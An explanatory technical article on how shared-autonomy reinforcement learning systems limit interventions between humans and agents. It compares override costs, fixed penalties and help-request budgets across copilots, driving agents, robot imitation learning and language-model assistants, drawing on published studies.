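# Penalties and budgets for interventions in shared-autonomy reinforcement learning

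## Shared control as a reinforcement learning problem

In shared autonomy, a person and a software agent control one machine together, and one of them can override the other. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Overrides, or interventions, are useful because they let one party catch the other's mistakes, but they also wear on people. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, warn that machines which often overrule their users without a clear reason frustrate them and lose their trust. People who have to keep correcting a machine get tired and then correct it late or wrongly. Researchers therefore try to train agents that complete the task with few overrides, either by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an override occurs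 or by setting a budget, an upper limit on the number of overrides.

In shared control, an agent can override a human, or a human can override an agent. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies the first case in Lunar Lander, a small video game that researchers use as a test bed. The player lands a spacecraft using a main engine and two side thrusters, with help from a copilot, an agent that receives the human's action at every step and may replace it with another. The player flies badly but can see the two flags that mark the landing site. The copilot can learn to fly because its inputs include the craft's position, speed and tilt, but they leave out the site, so it has no direct information about where to land.

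In a driving lesson, the student drives while an expert instructor watches and takes the wheel when the car is about to hit something. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) used this arrangement in a driving simulator, with a learning agent as the student and an already trained driving program as the instructor. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), the instructor was a person. This title uses "copilot" too, although here the human overrides the agent. A takeover is an unbroken run of steps during which the instructor drives.

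### States, actions and values

At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent receives a state, which describes the current situation. In Lunar Lander, the state is a list of eight numbers. The agent then picks an action, here one of six combinations of steering (left, right, off) and main engine (on, off). The environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that is high when things go well. The agent chooses actions using its policy, $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

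The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, not just at the next step. Its return from time $t$ is the sum of rewards from then on,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. As a rule of thumb the agent looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, used 0.99 for Lunar Lander, which means about 100 steps, or two seconds of a game that runs at 50 frames per second. A crash ten seconds away counts for less than one per cent of its full weight. This matters for overrides, since a copilot with a short horizon has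 little reason to correct a mistake early.

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. Agents rarely know these values and have to estimate them, usually with a neural network. Such an estimate is a critic. Q-learning, the algorithm behind the Lunar Lander copilot, trains one by moving the estimate for each recorded step toward

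$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$.

### Who decides, and whose action runs

For the copilot, the human is part of the environment. Tan and colleagues write its state as $\bar{s} = [s, a^h]$, the ordinary state together with the action $a^h$ that the human has just chosen. The copilot answers with its own action $a^a$, and that is the action which reaches the environment. An intervention happens whenever $a^a \neq a^h$. The probability of the next state has two factors,

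$$\bar{T}(\bar{s}, a^a, \bar{s}') = T(s, a^a, s')\,\pi_h(a^{h\prime} \mid s'),$$

where $T$ is the physics of the game and $\pi_h$ is the human's policy. Adding the human's action to the state is how the copilot can find a landing site that its inputs leave out: a player who keeps steering left is giving the site away.

The formula assumes that the human's next action depends only on the new state $s'$, and not on whether the copilot has just overruled them. Reddy and colleagues note that people steer by watching what their own commands do, so a copilot that keeps ignoring those commands will make them steer worse. A copilot trained under the formula's assumption cannot represent that harm, which is one reason to limit overrides separately from the task reward.

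The supervised learner in the driving lesson faces a different problem. It receives the ordinary state $s$ and proposes an action $a^a$. The human then decides whether to step in. If $I(s,a^a)$ is 1 when they do and 0 when they do not, the executed action is

$$\hat{a} = I(s,a^a)\,a^h + \bigl(1 - I(s,a^a)\bigr)\,a^a .$$

A copilot chooses its interventions directly, so a rule about how many it makes applies to its own actions. When an instructor intervenes instead, the learner can only influence those interventions indirectly, by proposing actions that the instructor will let through. The same penalty in the reward function can therefore have quite different effects in the two settings.

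### Data from a mixed policy

Since the executed action comes sometimes from the agent and sometimes from the human, the driving data follow neither party's policy. They follow a mixed policy, which Li and colleagues write (in slightly different symbols) as

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \pi_a(a \mid s)\bigl(1 - I(s,a)\bigr) + \pi_h(a \mid s)\,G(s),$$

where $\pi_a$ is the agent's policy and $G(s)$ is the probability that the agent proposes something the human rejects. Suppose the car in front is slowing down. The agent would hold its speed with probability 0.7 and accelerate with probability 0.3. The instructor tolerates holding but brakes whenever the agent tries to accelerate. The mixed policy then holds with probability 0.7, brakes with probability 0.3 and never accelerates. It is a fairly safe driver. The agent by itself never brakes, and three times in ten it speeds up toward the car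 in front.

A critic trained on these data can easily end up estimating the value of the mixed policy of human and agent rather than that of the agent alone. Li and colleagues point out that this is true of their learned value, and that an agent that simply maximises it fails once the human is gone.

Whether an agent can learn from such data also depends on its learning algorithm. On-policy methods need actions that the agent's current policy selected, while off-policy methods can learn from actions that anyone selected, including a human demonstrator. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) distinguishes the two by which action's value the algorithm passes back to the previous state. An on-policy method passes back the value of the action that the policy took, even if that action was a bad experiment, while an off-policy method may pass back the value of the best action. Q-learning is off-policy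 because its target uses the maximum value over actions. An off-policy method can therefore learn the value of braking from a step in which the instructor brakes.

The record doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had accelerated. At every step of a takeover, the agent's proposed action isn't carried out, so the critic has to estimate its value without observing the result. If the estimate is too high, the agent will keep proposing the same action. Peng and colleagues addressed this by adding Conservative Q-Learning, a technique for learning from fixed datasets. On the takeover steps, it lowers the estimated values of the agent's actions and raises those of the expert's.

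That is sensible if the expert really is better, which is less clear with ordinary people. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight participants supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks, and the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. So an override is some evidence that the agent was wrong, but often not very strong.

### A copilot with a tolerance setting

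Reddy and colleagues wanted their copilot to leave the player in charge unless the player's action was clearly bad. A plain Q-learning agent would take the highest-value action every time and ignore the player except as a source of hints. Their copilot does something milder. In each state it first subtracts the value of the worst action from all the estimates, giving $Q'(\bar{s},a) = Q(\bar{s},a) - \min_{a'} Q(\bar{s},a')$. It then keeps every action that satisfies

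$$Q'(\bar{s},a) \ge (1-\alpha)\,Q'(\bar{s},a^*),$$

where $a^*$ is the best action, and from those it executes the one most similar to what the player chose. If the player's own action passes the test, that is the one it executes. If not, the copilot may still keep part of it, for instance the steering, and change only the engine. The tolerance $\alpha$ runs from 0, where only the best action passes, to 1, where everything passes and the player always gets their way. The off-policy character of Q-learning is what makes this possible, because the critic can learn from whatever action the rule ends up executing.

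Twelve people each played 30 episodes alone and 30 with a copilot at $\alpha = 0.6$, and every one of them landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot. The human and copilot together succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but also crashed more often. Players complained that the copilot was inconsistent and that it stabilised the craft too aggressively, which slowed the descent.

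A player can tell very little from $\alpha = 0.6$ about how often the copilot will overrule them, because the cut-off depends on the spread of action values in each state. If the best action is worth 10 and the worst −30, the cut-off is −14, so the copilot allows an action worth −10, which loses 20 points relative to the best. If the best action is worth 10 and the worst 8, the cut-off is 8.8, so the copilot overrules an action worth 8.5, which would have lost only 1.5 points. Setting $\alpha$ therefore caps neither the loss from a bad action nor the number of overrides.

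The effect of a given $\alpha$ also depends on the player, since a good pilot rarely falls below the cut-off and a poor one does so constantly. When Reddy and colleagues tried a range of settings with simulated pilots, the best value was 0 for a pilot that only fired the side thrusters toward the site, and about 0.5 for pilots that reacted late or pressed wrong keys at random. They chose 0.6 for the human players by judgement, based on the difficulty of the game and an average player's skill. The effect of a given $\alpha$ also changes during training, because the critic changes.

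Tan and colleagues call the tolerance a "black-box hyperparameter" for this reason. Lowering it tends to produce more interventions, but its value doesn't tell the user how many to expect. They instead let the user state the quantity of interest, such as at most 50 interventions in an episode or an intervention rate (interventions divided by time steps) of 0.1. Training may not achieve the stated rate, but the user can check whether it does.

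### Newer forms of shared control

Control can also be shared by adding a correction to the human's command instead of replacing it. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, trained a residual copilot that works this way. A person moves a robot arm remotely, and the copilot corrects the arm's alignment while they thread a nut or insert a peg. The copilot trained in simulation with a simulated operator, which the team built from less than five minutes of recorded operation. In a study with sixteen operators, it raised success rates and generally shortened completion times. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed people behave the same with a copilot as without one, which is also a weakness of the Lunar Lander model.

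Counting overrides works poorly for the residual copilot, which adjusts nearly every command. By the test $a^a \neq a^h$, it intervenes almost all the time, yet its users reported less workload and more satisfaction. The size of a correction seems to matter at least as much as its occurrence. The same difficulty arises when a human corrects a robot. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator either take over fully or add small movements while the robot's policy stays in control, and the executed command combines both inputs.

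Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, step back and describe shared control in general as three stages: one party proposes an action, the other evaluates it, and some action is then executed. In their advisory mode the human accepts the robot's proposal with a certain probability $\rho$ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. They give an example with three bridges. A short-sighted human would choose a safe bridge worth 16.6. The robot alone would choose one worth about 120. If the robot instead proposes a third bridge, and the human agrees to cross it, the result is worth about 132. The value of giving advice is then

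$$V = 132\rho + 16.6\,(1-\rho),$$

which beats full autonomy only if the human accepts at least about 90 per cent of the time. An attentive human at $\rho = 0.95$ makes advice worth 126, and a distracted one at 0.2 makes it worth about 40. These figures mix the two parties' rewards and horizons, so the exact threshold means little. The example does show that a rejection can be expensive even when nobody has attached a penalty to it, simply because the fallback is worse than the proposal.

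In the bridge example, the penalty for a rejection arises from the task itself, but in most systems the task reward does not include a player's annoyance or an instructor's fatigue. The designer has to add these by hand, which means choosing a penalty for a single override in the same units as the reward and deciding whether a small correction should be penalised as much as a full takeover. Alternatively, the designer can leave the penalty unspecified and decide how many overrides to allow. This turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process, where the agent maximises reward while keeping an expected cost, here the expected number of overrides, under a limit.

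## What counts as an intervention and how it is costed

A penalty or a budget needs a cost for every time step that is zero while neither party overrides the other and positive when one does. Researchers have used several such costs, and the same stretch of driving can have a low cost under one definition and a high cost under another.

With $a^a_t$ and $a^h_t$ as the agent's and the human's actions at step $t$, and $I_t$ equal to 1 while the instructor drives and 0 otherwise, four common costs are

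$$
\begin{aligned}
c^{\text{mismatch}}_t &= 1 \text{ if } a^a_t \neq a^h_t, \text{ otherwise } 0,\\
c^{\text{step}}_t &= I_t,\\
c^{\text{start}}_t &= I_t\,(1 - I_{t-1}),\\
c^{\text{cosine}}_t &= 1 - \frac{a^a_t \cdot a^h_t}{\lVert a^a_t\rVert\,\lVert a^h_t\rVert}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The mismatch cost suits Lunar Lander, which has six possible actions. The step cost applies to every step the instructor controls, and the start cost only to the first step of each takeover. The cosine cost depends on the angle between the two actions, treated as vectors. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

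### One takeover under each cost

Suppose an action in the driving lesson is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. The first is the steering, with negative for left, and the second is the pedals, with negative for braking. The agent is heading for a parked van and at every step proposes (0, 0.5), which means straight ahead with moderate acceleration. The instructor takes over for ten steps. For the first four they brake and steer left, (−0.6, −0.8). For the next three they accelerate past the van, still steering left, (−0.6, 0.8). For the last three they take the same action the agent proposes, (0, 0.5), and then let go of the wheel.

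| Cost | Steps 1–4 | Steps 5–7 | Steps 8–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Step | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine, at every step | 7.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Cosine, at the first step only | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

The step cost penalizes the agent for three steps on which its action matched the instructor's. The start cost would still be 1 even if the takeover lasted a thousand steps. Li and colleagues used the version in the last row for their driving agent.

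The mismatch and cosine costs can be computed only when both actions are known. A copilot always has both, but in the driving lesson the instructor supplies an action only while driving, so a disagreement adds no cost if the instructor doesn't take over.

### Continuous controls need a threshold or a distance

The mismatch cost in the table is 7 only because the example uses round numbers. If the instructor had pressed the pedal to 0.503 instead of 0.5, the last three steps would count too, for a total of 10. Two continuous commands are practically never identical, so the mismatch cost is 1 on practically every step, however good the agent is. Training could not bring such an agent under a limit of one override in ten steps. A copilot can avoid this only if its design lets it pass on the human's command unchanged.

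One remedy is to count a mismatch only when the distance between the two actions reaches a threshold $\beta$:

$$c_t = 1 \text{ if } \lVert a^a_t - a^h_t\rVert \ge \beta, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

In the example, the distance is about 1.43 while the instructor brakes, 0.67 while they pass the van and 0 at the end. The total is 7 with a threshold of 0.5 and 4 with a threshold of 1. The intervention rate therefore depends on the threshold the designer picked, and rates aren't comparable between systems that use different thresholds or different units for steering and braking.

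The cosine cost needs no threshold, but it ignores how large the actions are. If the agent touches the brake and the instructor slams it, both actions point in the same direction and the cost is 0. With a single control, such as steering, the cost can only be 0 or 2. The cost is undefined when either action is zero.

Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, measure the size of an override directly. Their controller picks the command $u$ that minimises

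$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(u - u^r)^\top Q_u\,(u - u^r),$$

where $u^r$ is the user's command and the matrix $Q_u$ sets the weight of each control. This is a squared distance, so a correction half as large costs a quarter as much. That seems a better fit for an assistant like the residual copilot. The cost no longer gives a number of interventions, though, and a user would find "at most 50 overrides" much easier to understand than a limit on summed squares.

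### Late reactions blame the wrong action

The choice of cost also depends on what the cost is meant to represent. In the driving lesson, it usually represents a mistake by the agent, so the timing of the override matters, because people override the agent some time after the mistake.

Suppose the agent turns toward a barrier at step 20 and starts to steer back at step 24. The instructor reacts to the turn by taking the wheel at step 25 and also steering back. A constant cost of 1 falls on step 25, even though the agent was doing the right thing at that step. Li and colleagues give this problem as a reason for the cosine cost. At step 25 both the agent and the instructor are steering away from the barrier, so the angle between their actions is small and the cosine cost is almost zero.

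The cosine cost, however, doesn't shift the blame to the earlier mistake. Li and colleagues train a critic to estimate future intervention costs, which passes part of each cost back to earlier actions. With a discount of 0.99, a constant cost at step 25 adds about 0.95 to the estimated cost of the bad turn at step 20, so the bad turn and the good correction get nearly equal blame. Under the cosine cost, neither gets much unless the agent was still doing something wrong when the instructor intervened.

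Li and colleagues penalize only the first step of a takeover because, they say, the action at that step is the one that went against the human's wishes. This justification is weaker if people react late, since the action they objected to often came earlier.

Li and colleagues compared the two costs by training an agent with each and then testing it on new roads without an instructor. The agent trained with the cosine cost reached its destination in 83 per cent of episodes. The one trained with a constant cost of 1 never did, because it had learned to stay where it started. It had fewer safety violations, 0.42 per episode against 0.79, as would be expected of a car that doesn't move. They think badly timed interventions kept this agent from learning to drive.

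*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with a related method that also penalises the agent for disturbing the traffic behind it. The agent succeeded in 85 per cent of test episodes when trained with the cosine cost and 2 per cent when trained with the constant cost, where it again stood still.

The gap is very large, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. Both groups ran the constant-cost version once, with one human supervisor. The two papers also report the same success rate, to three decimal places, in another comparison, on how often the human takes over. That is an odd coincidence for separate runs with different drivers, so the papers may not be two independent confirmations.

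The comparison also changes both the shape and the average size of the penalty. If the instructor's and the agent's actions usually point in roughly similar directions, the cosine cost averages well below 1, and a constant cost of 1 is a much heavier penalty. A car that doesn't move is the expected result of too heavy a penalty, whatever the penalty's shape. Testing a constant cost with the same average as the cosine cost would show whether shape or size explains the result.

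### The time it takes to switch

An override takes up someone's time whether or not the agent was at fault. A person who supervises a robot while doing something else has to stop, work out what the robot is doing, and take the controls. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, gave this a price. They worked on interactive imitation learning, in which a robot has no reward to maximise and learns by copying what the human does during takeovers. They defined the human's burden as

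$$B = L \cdot C + D,$$

where $C$ is the number of switches of control in either direction, $D$ is the number of actions that the human performs, and $L$ is the time that one switch takes, measured in actions. Someone who takes over ten times for two actions each has a burden of $20L + 20$. Someone who takes over twice for ten actions each has a burden of $4L + 20$. The step cost is 20 for both people. If a switch takes as long as 30 actions, the first burden is 620 and the second is 140.

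LazyDAgger changes an earlier algorithm, SafeDAgger, in which the robot predicts how far its action would be from the human's and hands control to the human when the distance passes a threshold. SafeDAgger uses the same prediction to decide when the robot takes control back, so control can switch back and forth rapidly when the prediction stays near the threshold. LazyDAgger returns control to the robot only when the distance falls below a second, lower threshold. During a takeover, it measures the distance from the human's actual action instead of predicting it. These changes make takeovers less frequent and longer.

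On a real robot arm that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, Hoque and colleagues ran ten trials with each rule. The SafeDAgger rule led to 53 switches, 34 human actions and 2 successes. The LazyDAgger rule led to 21 switches, 43 human actions and 8 successes. The step cost favours SafeDAgger here, and the number of switches favours LazyDAgger. The two burdens are equal when

$$53L + 34 = 21L + 43,$$

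which gives $L \approx 0.28$, so LazyDAgger is cheaper as soon as a switch takes about a third as long as one action. That will nearly always be true with fabric, where one action is a whole pick and pull. In three simulated walking tasks, with a trained program as the supervisor, the break-even values were 0, 4.3 and 7.6 actions.

Longer takeovers don't help every learner. When Li and colleagues had their instructor take over less often and drive for longer each time, the agent's success rate fell from 83 to about 40 per cent, in a single run. Their agent is penalised only at the start of a takeover, so it gets few penalties to learn from when takeovers are long, whereas a robot that copies the human can learn from every step of the demonstration.

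### Asking for help within a budget

SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger both ask for help when they predict that the robot's action will differ from the human's. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) argues that this disagreement is a poor guide to danger. A gripper moving through empty space can take a very different path from the human's without harm, while a small difference can make a grasp fail.

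Their algorithm also has the robot ask for help when a state is novel or risky. To detect novelty, the robot trains several copies of its policy on different samples of the human's data. When the copies output very different actions, the state is probably unfamiliar. Risk is 1 minus a critic's estimate of the chance of completing the task from the current state, discounted for the time it will take. Risk matters in states that are familiar but difficult, such as when a ring is about to go over a peg.

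The user sets a budget, the share of time steps on which the robot may ask for help. If the budget is 1 per cent, the algorithm sets the novelty threshold so that 1 per cent of the states the robot has visited lie above it, and sets the risk threshold the same way. Since each trigger gets its own 1 per cent, the total can approach 2 per cent. In a simulated task where the robot threads a ring over a cylinder, novelty caused requests on 1.15 per cent of steps and risk on 0.79 per cent. Hoque and colleagues describe both rates as approximately within the budget, but the person at the controls must respond to both kinds of request, which total 1.94 per cent of steps.

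The budget covers requests for help but not the length of the resulting takeovers. During training on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 human actions per successful episode, compared with 3.89 takeovers and 19.8 human actions for SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger's start cost was therefore less than a quarter of SafeDAgger's, but its step cost was more than twice as high. On these averages, it saves the human time only if switching into and out of control takes more than about eight steps per takeover. Without human help, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, against 24 for SafeDAgger, so a single count taken during training would have missed most of the benefit of the human's time.

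### Who decides to intervene

A robot that asks for help uses a learned model to decide when the human should step in. In Li and colleagues' driving lesson, the human decides. A fixed rule can also decide, and Huang and colleagues describe one from earlier work in which an already trained expert takes over whenever the probability that it would choose the agent's action is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the expert overrides any action it would choose less than 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues preferred a human for their own experiments because what makes a traffic situation dangerous is hard to quantify.

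The meaning of the intervention rate depends on what triggers interventions. Under a fixed rule, the rate falls when the agent gets better at satisfying the rule or when somebody changes the threshold. With a human in charge, it can also fall because the person is tired, distracted or too trusting, which makes the agent seem to have improved when it hasn't. When a model triggers interventions, the rate includes the model's false alarms and leaves out the failures it didn't predict. LazyDAgger's two failed fabric trials were unpredicted failures, in which the robot was about to do something quite different from what the human would have done but didn't request an intervention.

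A human who decides when to intervene has to watch all the time, and none of the four costs includes this watching. Hoque and colleagues tested how much this matters by having ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. Participants played a card-matching game between requests when the robots asked for help, but couldn't play when they decided for themselves when to intervene, because they had to watch all three robots.

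| Who decides | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | no game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants found ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger less frustrating and less mentally demanding than SafeDAgger or deciding for themselves when to take over. LazyDAgger and the human-led version had nearly the same number of takeovers and completed the same number of tasks. A cost based on takeovers would be nearly the same for both, although LazyDAgger left people free to do something else and the human-led version took up all their attention.

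### Whether fewer interventions feel better

When a copilot overrides a human, the cost usually represents the user's loss of control. Tan and colleagues limit their copilot's interventions to improve the user's experience. This assumes that people are happier when the copilot overrides them less, and the evidence for that is mixed.

The largest study here is by Chaubey and colleagues, with 66 participants. Each steered a simulated robot with a joystick through a maze of five obstacles, once alone and once with an assistive controller. Half had the controller first. Before the study, the designers computed a set of states from which some command can always keep the robot safe. At each step the controller made the smallest change to the user's acceleration that would keep the robot inside this set, or no change if none was needed.

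After each run, participants answered eight questions on five-point scales. Six came from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration. The other two were about whether participants had felt safe and whether the robot had accurately followed their actions. Chaubey and colleagues also recorded collisions and completion times.

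Every measure was better with the controller, and the differences were significant at the 0.001 level, except for time pressure, which was significant only at the 0.05 level. Nobody collided with anything while the controller was on, and people finished sooner, even though the times for unaided driving excluded delays from crashes. Chaubey and colleagues report significance levels but no effect sizes. The improvements are very unlikely to be due to chance, but with 66 people who each tried both versions, even a modest difference can be highly significant.

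Most surprisingly, people felt that the robot followed their actions more accurately when a controller was changing some of those actions. Perhaps a crash, after which the robot jumped back to the last goal, felt like a greater loss of control than a nudge away from the wall. One participant reported taking shorter and more aggressive routes with the controller. Those who had used it first were slower when they later drove alone, which Chaubey and colleagues read as a possible sign of reliance.

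Unaided driving involved no interventions but didn't give the best experience, so fewer interventions don't always mean a better one. But the study doesn't compare a controller that intervenes often with one that intervenes rarely, which is the choice a designer makes when setting a budget. An earlier 20-person experiment, in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019), had the same limitation because it also compared minimal assistance with none.

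Some studies compare kinds or amounts of help. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) compares an assistant that starts helping before it is sure of the user's goal with the standard approach, which first predicts the goal and then blends the robot's command with the user's. People finished faster and gave less input with the new assistant, but their ratings were divided, and users described a trade-off between speed and control over the robot. A copilot that minimised the user's effort could therefore do well on every objective measure and still annoy many of its users.

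The PsyPost news report *Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* describes an experiment in which 30 healthy adults tried three levels of robot autonomy. At the middle level, users picked a landmark with an eye tracker and the robot moved there by itself. At the highest level, they chose only a goal, such as an item of food, and the robot did everything else. The report favours the middle level. If that holds up, a rule that pushes interventions toward zero would give users too little help.

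Part of the difficulty is that "experience" covers several things. *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) reports a 24-person study in which the robot's level of autonomy affected both how hard the task felt and how much people trusted the robot. The study found no clear interaction between the two and recommends treating them as distinct. A copilot might lower someone's workload without earning their trust, and a count of overrides can't show which of the two has changed.

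*Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian et al., 2026) found a similar split between control and satisfaction. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, operated a pair of remote robot arms. One group worked unaided. In the second, a geometric rule decided when a robot arm should take over part of the task. In the third, a model triggered the takeover when it estimated from the user's face, pulse and arm movements that they had been frustrated, stressed, tired or sad for at least a second. During a takeover, the arm followed its own planned path and ignored the user's commands.

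On a scale from 0 to 10, the unaided group rated their sense of control at 6.07, the group with the rule at 6.70 and the group with the emotion model at 7.47. The group with the emotion model was nevertheless slightly less satisfied than the group with the rule. On the first task, the unaided group reported the lowest mental workload, at 4.30, compared with 5.90 and 6.20 for the other two groups.

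These differences may be due to chance, since each group had ten people and there were no significance tests. Good timing is also a doubtful explanation for the high rating of control, because the model identified the right one of seven emotional states only about 26 per cent of the time.

Liang and colleagues' observations of what went wrong are perhaps more useful than the averages. The system displayed a message when it was about to help, but participants were focused on the camera image and often missed it. An arm would then start to move by itself while they were still trying to steer it. All four costs are the same for an unexpected override like this as for one the user expected.

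## A fixed penalty for each intervention

The most direct way to stop a copilot from overruling its user too often is to subtract a fixed amount from its reward each time it does so. With the mismatch cost, the penalised reward at step $t$ is

$$\bar r_t = r_t - \lambda\, c^{\text{mismatch}}_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ is the penalty, a number the designer picks before training. The rest of the training stays the same, so any standard algorithm will do, including Q-learning.

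The penalty produces a simple rule about when to intervene. Let $U(s,a)$ be the penalised return that the copilot can expect if action $a$ reaches the environment in state $s$, leaving out any penalty for the current step. If the copilot passes on the human's action $a^h$, it can expect $U(s,a^h)$. If it executes some other action $a$, it can expect $U(s,a) - \lambda$. The best replacement is the action with the highest $U$, so a copilot that has learned these values correctly intervenes exactly when

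$$\max_a U(s,a) - U(s,a^h) > \lambda .$$

The left side is the gain in long-run value from stepping in. The copilot intervenes only where that gain exceeds the penalty.

Long-run value includes the penalties for later interventions, and these can change the decision. Write $U = S - \lambda M$, where $S$ is the task reward the copilot can expect and $M$ is the number of later interventions, both discounted. With $a^*$ as the best replacement, the rule becomes

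$$S(s,a^*) - S(s,a^h) > \lambda\,\bigl[1 + M(s,a^*) - M(s,a^h)\bigr].$$

Suppose levelling the spacecraft now takes one override and makes three later ones unnecessary. The bracket is then $1 - 3 = -2$, so the copilot steps in even if that loses a little task reward. A penalty can therefore make a copilot intervene earlier as well as less often.

Unlike Reddy and colleagues' tolerance setting, the penalty caps the loss that the copilot will allow. At a penalty of 5, the copilot overrules an action that loses 20 points and allows one that loses 1.5. However, it takes less account of the user's choice than their copilot does, because the penalty is the same for a small change and a large one. Once the gain exceeds the penalty, the copilot executes the action it rates highest, even if a milder correction would have been almost as good.

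### Three kinds of situation

A hypothetical example shows how the penalty determines the number of interventions. Twice per episode, the pilot is about to crash, and stepping in is worth 10 points of long-run value each time. The craft drifts off course five times, and stepping in is worth 4 points each time. The pilot wastes some fuel twenty times, and stepping in is worth 1 point each time. Intervening in one situation does not affect the others.

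| Penalty | The copilot steps in for | Interventions per episode | Points gained, before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | near-crashes | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | near-crashes and drift | 7 | 40 |
| 0.5 | all three | 27 | 60 |

Each kind of situation contributes 20 points, but near-crashes account for 2 interventions and wasted fuel for 20. At the lowest penalty, most overrides therefore address wasted fuel, which the pilot may hardly care about.

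The number of interventions changes in jumps as the penalty varies. Any penalty between 4 and 10 gives 2 interventions, so a designer who tries 5, 7 and 9 will see no difference, but lowering the penalty from 4.1 to 3.9 more than triples the count. The count also depends on the pilot. At a penalty of 5, a pilot who nearly crashes only once per episode gets one intervention, even if the copilot is not retrained.

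Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the game or the best way to play it, but stepping in is now worth 100, 40 or 10 points. A penalty of 5 is below all three, so the copilot intervenes 27 times instead of 2. The designer has to raise the penalty to 50 to restore the old behaviour, and has to retune it whenever the reward scale changes. Tan and colleagues, whose simulated pilots did best with a fixed penalty, say its main drawback is that the designer has to understand the reward function in full to choose a good value.

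### Charging an agent for help

An agent that asks for help decides when to hand control to a helper, much as a copilot decides when to take control from the human. The designer can penalize the agent for each request, and several recent papers describe language models trained this way.

In *PACT* (2026), a language model decides whether a robot assistant should put a question to its user. One version of the model learns from a reward that includes a charge $c$ for each question. The reward is 1 for correctly staying silent, $1-c$ for a question that was needed, $-c$ for one that wasn't, and $-1$ for failing to ask when it should have. If $p$ is the probability that the question is needed, asking has an expected reward of $p - c$ and staying silent has $1 - 2p$. Looking only at the current step, the model should ask when

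$$p > \frac{1+c}{3}.$$

With a penalty of 0.2, that means a probability above 0.4, and with a penalty of 0.8, a probability above 0.6. The penalty alone does not keep the number of questions low on a day full of unclear requests, so *PACT* also enforces a daily limit on questions when the robot is in use.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) penalizes only bad questions. It trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight language model, on database and software tasks with known obstacles that call for asking a human. The model earned 0.3 for a question about one of these obstacles and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated question. With these values, a question is worth asking if it has more than a one-in-four chance of being relevant. Because there is no penalty for taking up the person's time with a good question, this reward teaches a model to ask good questions but gives it no reason to ask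 fewer of them.

*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of a penalty on requests, although the helper was a stronger model or a search procedure, not a person. A small language model had to find objects and follow ambiguous household instructions in a text simulation. It received a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of $r$ for each request. The model should therefore ask when asking raises its chance of success by more than $r$ times the extra use of help, which is the copilot's rule in terms of $S$ and $M$.

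Min and colleagues did not train a new agent for every penalty. They ran the small model on the training tasks while giving it help at random steps, and recorded which states led to which. A second model learned to estimate the chance of success from each state. With this record, they could calculate the best policy and the expected number of requests for any penalty within minutes, adjust the penalty until the number suited them, and then train a model to imitate the policy. On the harder type of task, with the stronger model as helper, they got these results:

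| Penalty | Requests expected | Requests made | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help available | – | 0 | 30% |
| High | 0.4 | 0.4 | 47.5% |
| Medium | 0.8 | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| Low | 1.1 | 2.2 | 60% |
| Help at every step | – | 7.8 | 67.5% |

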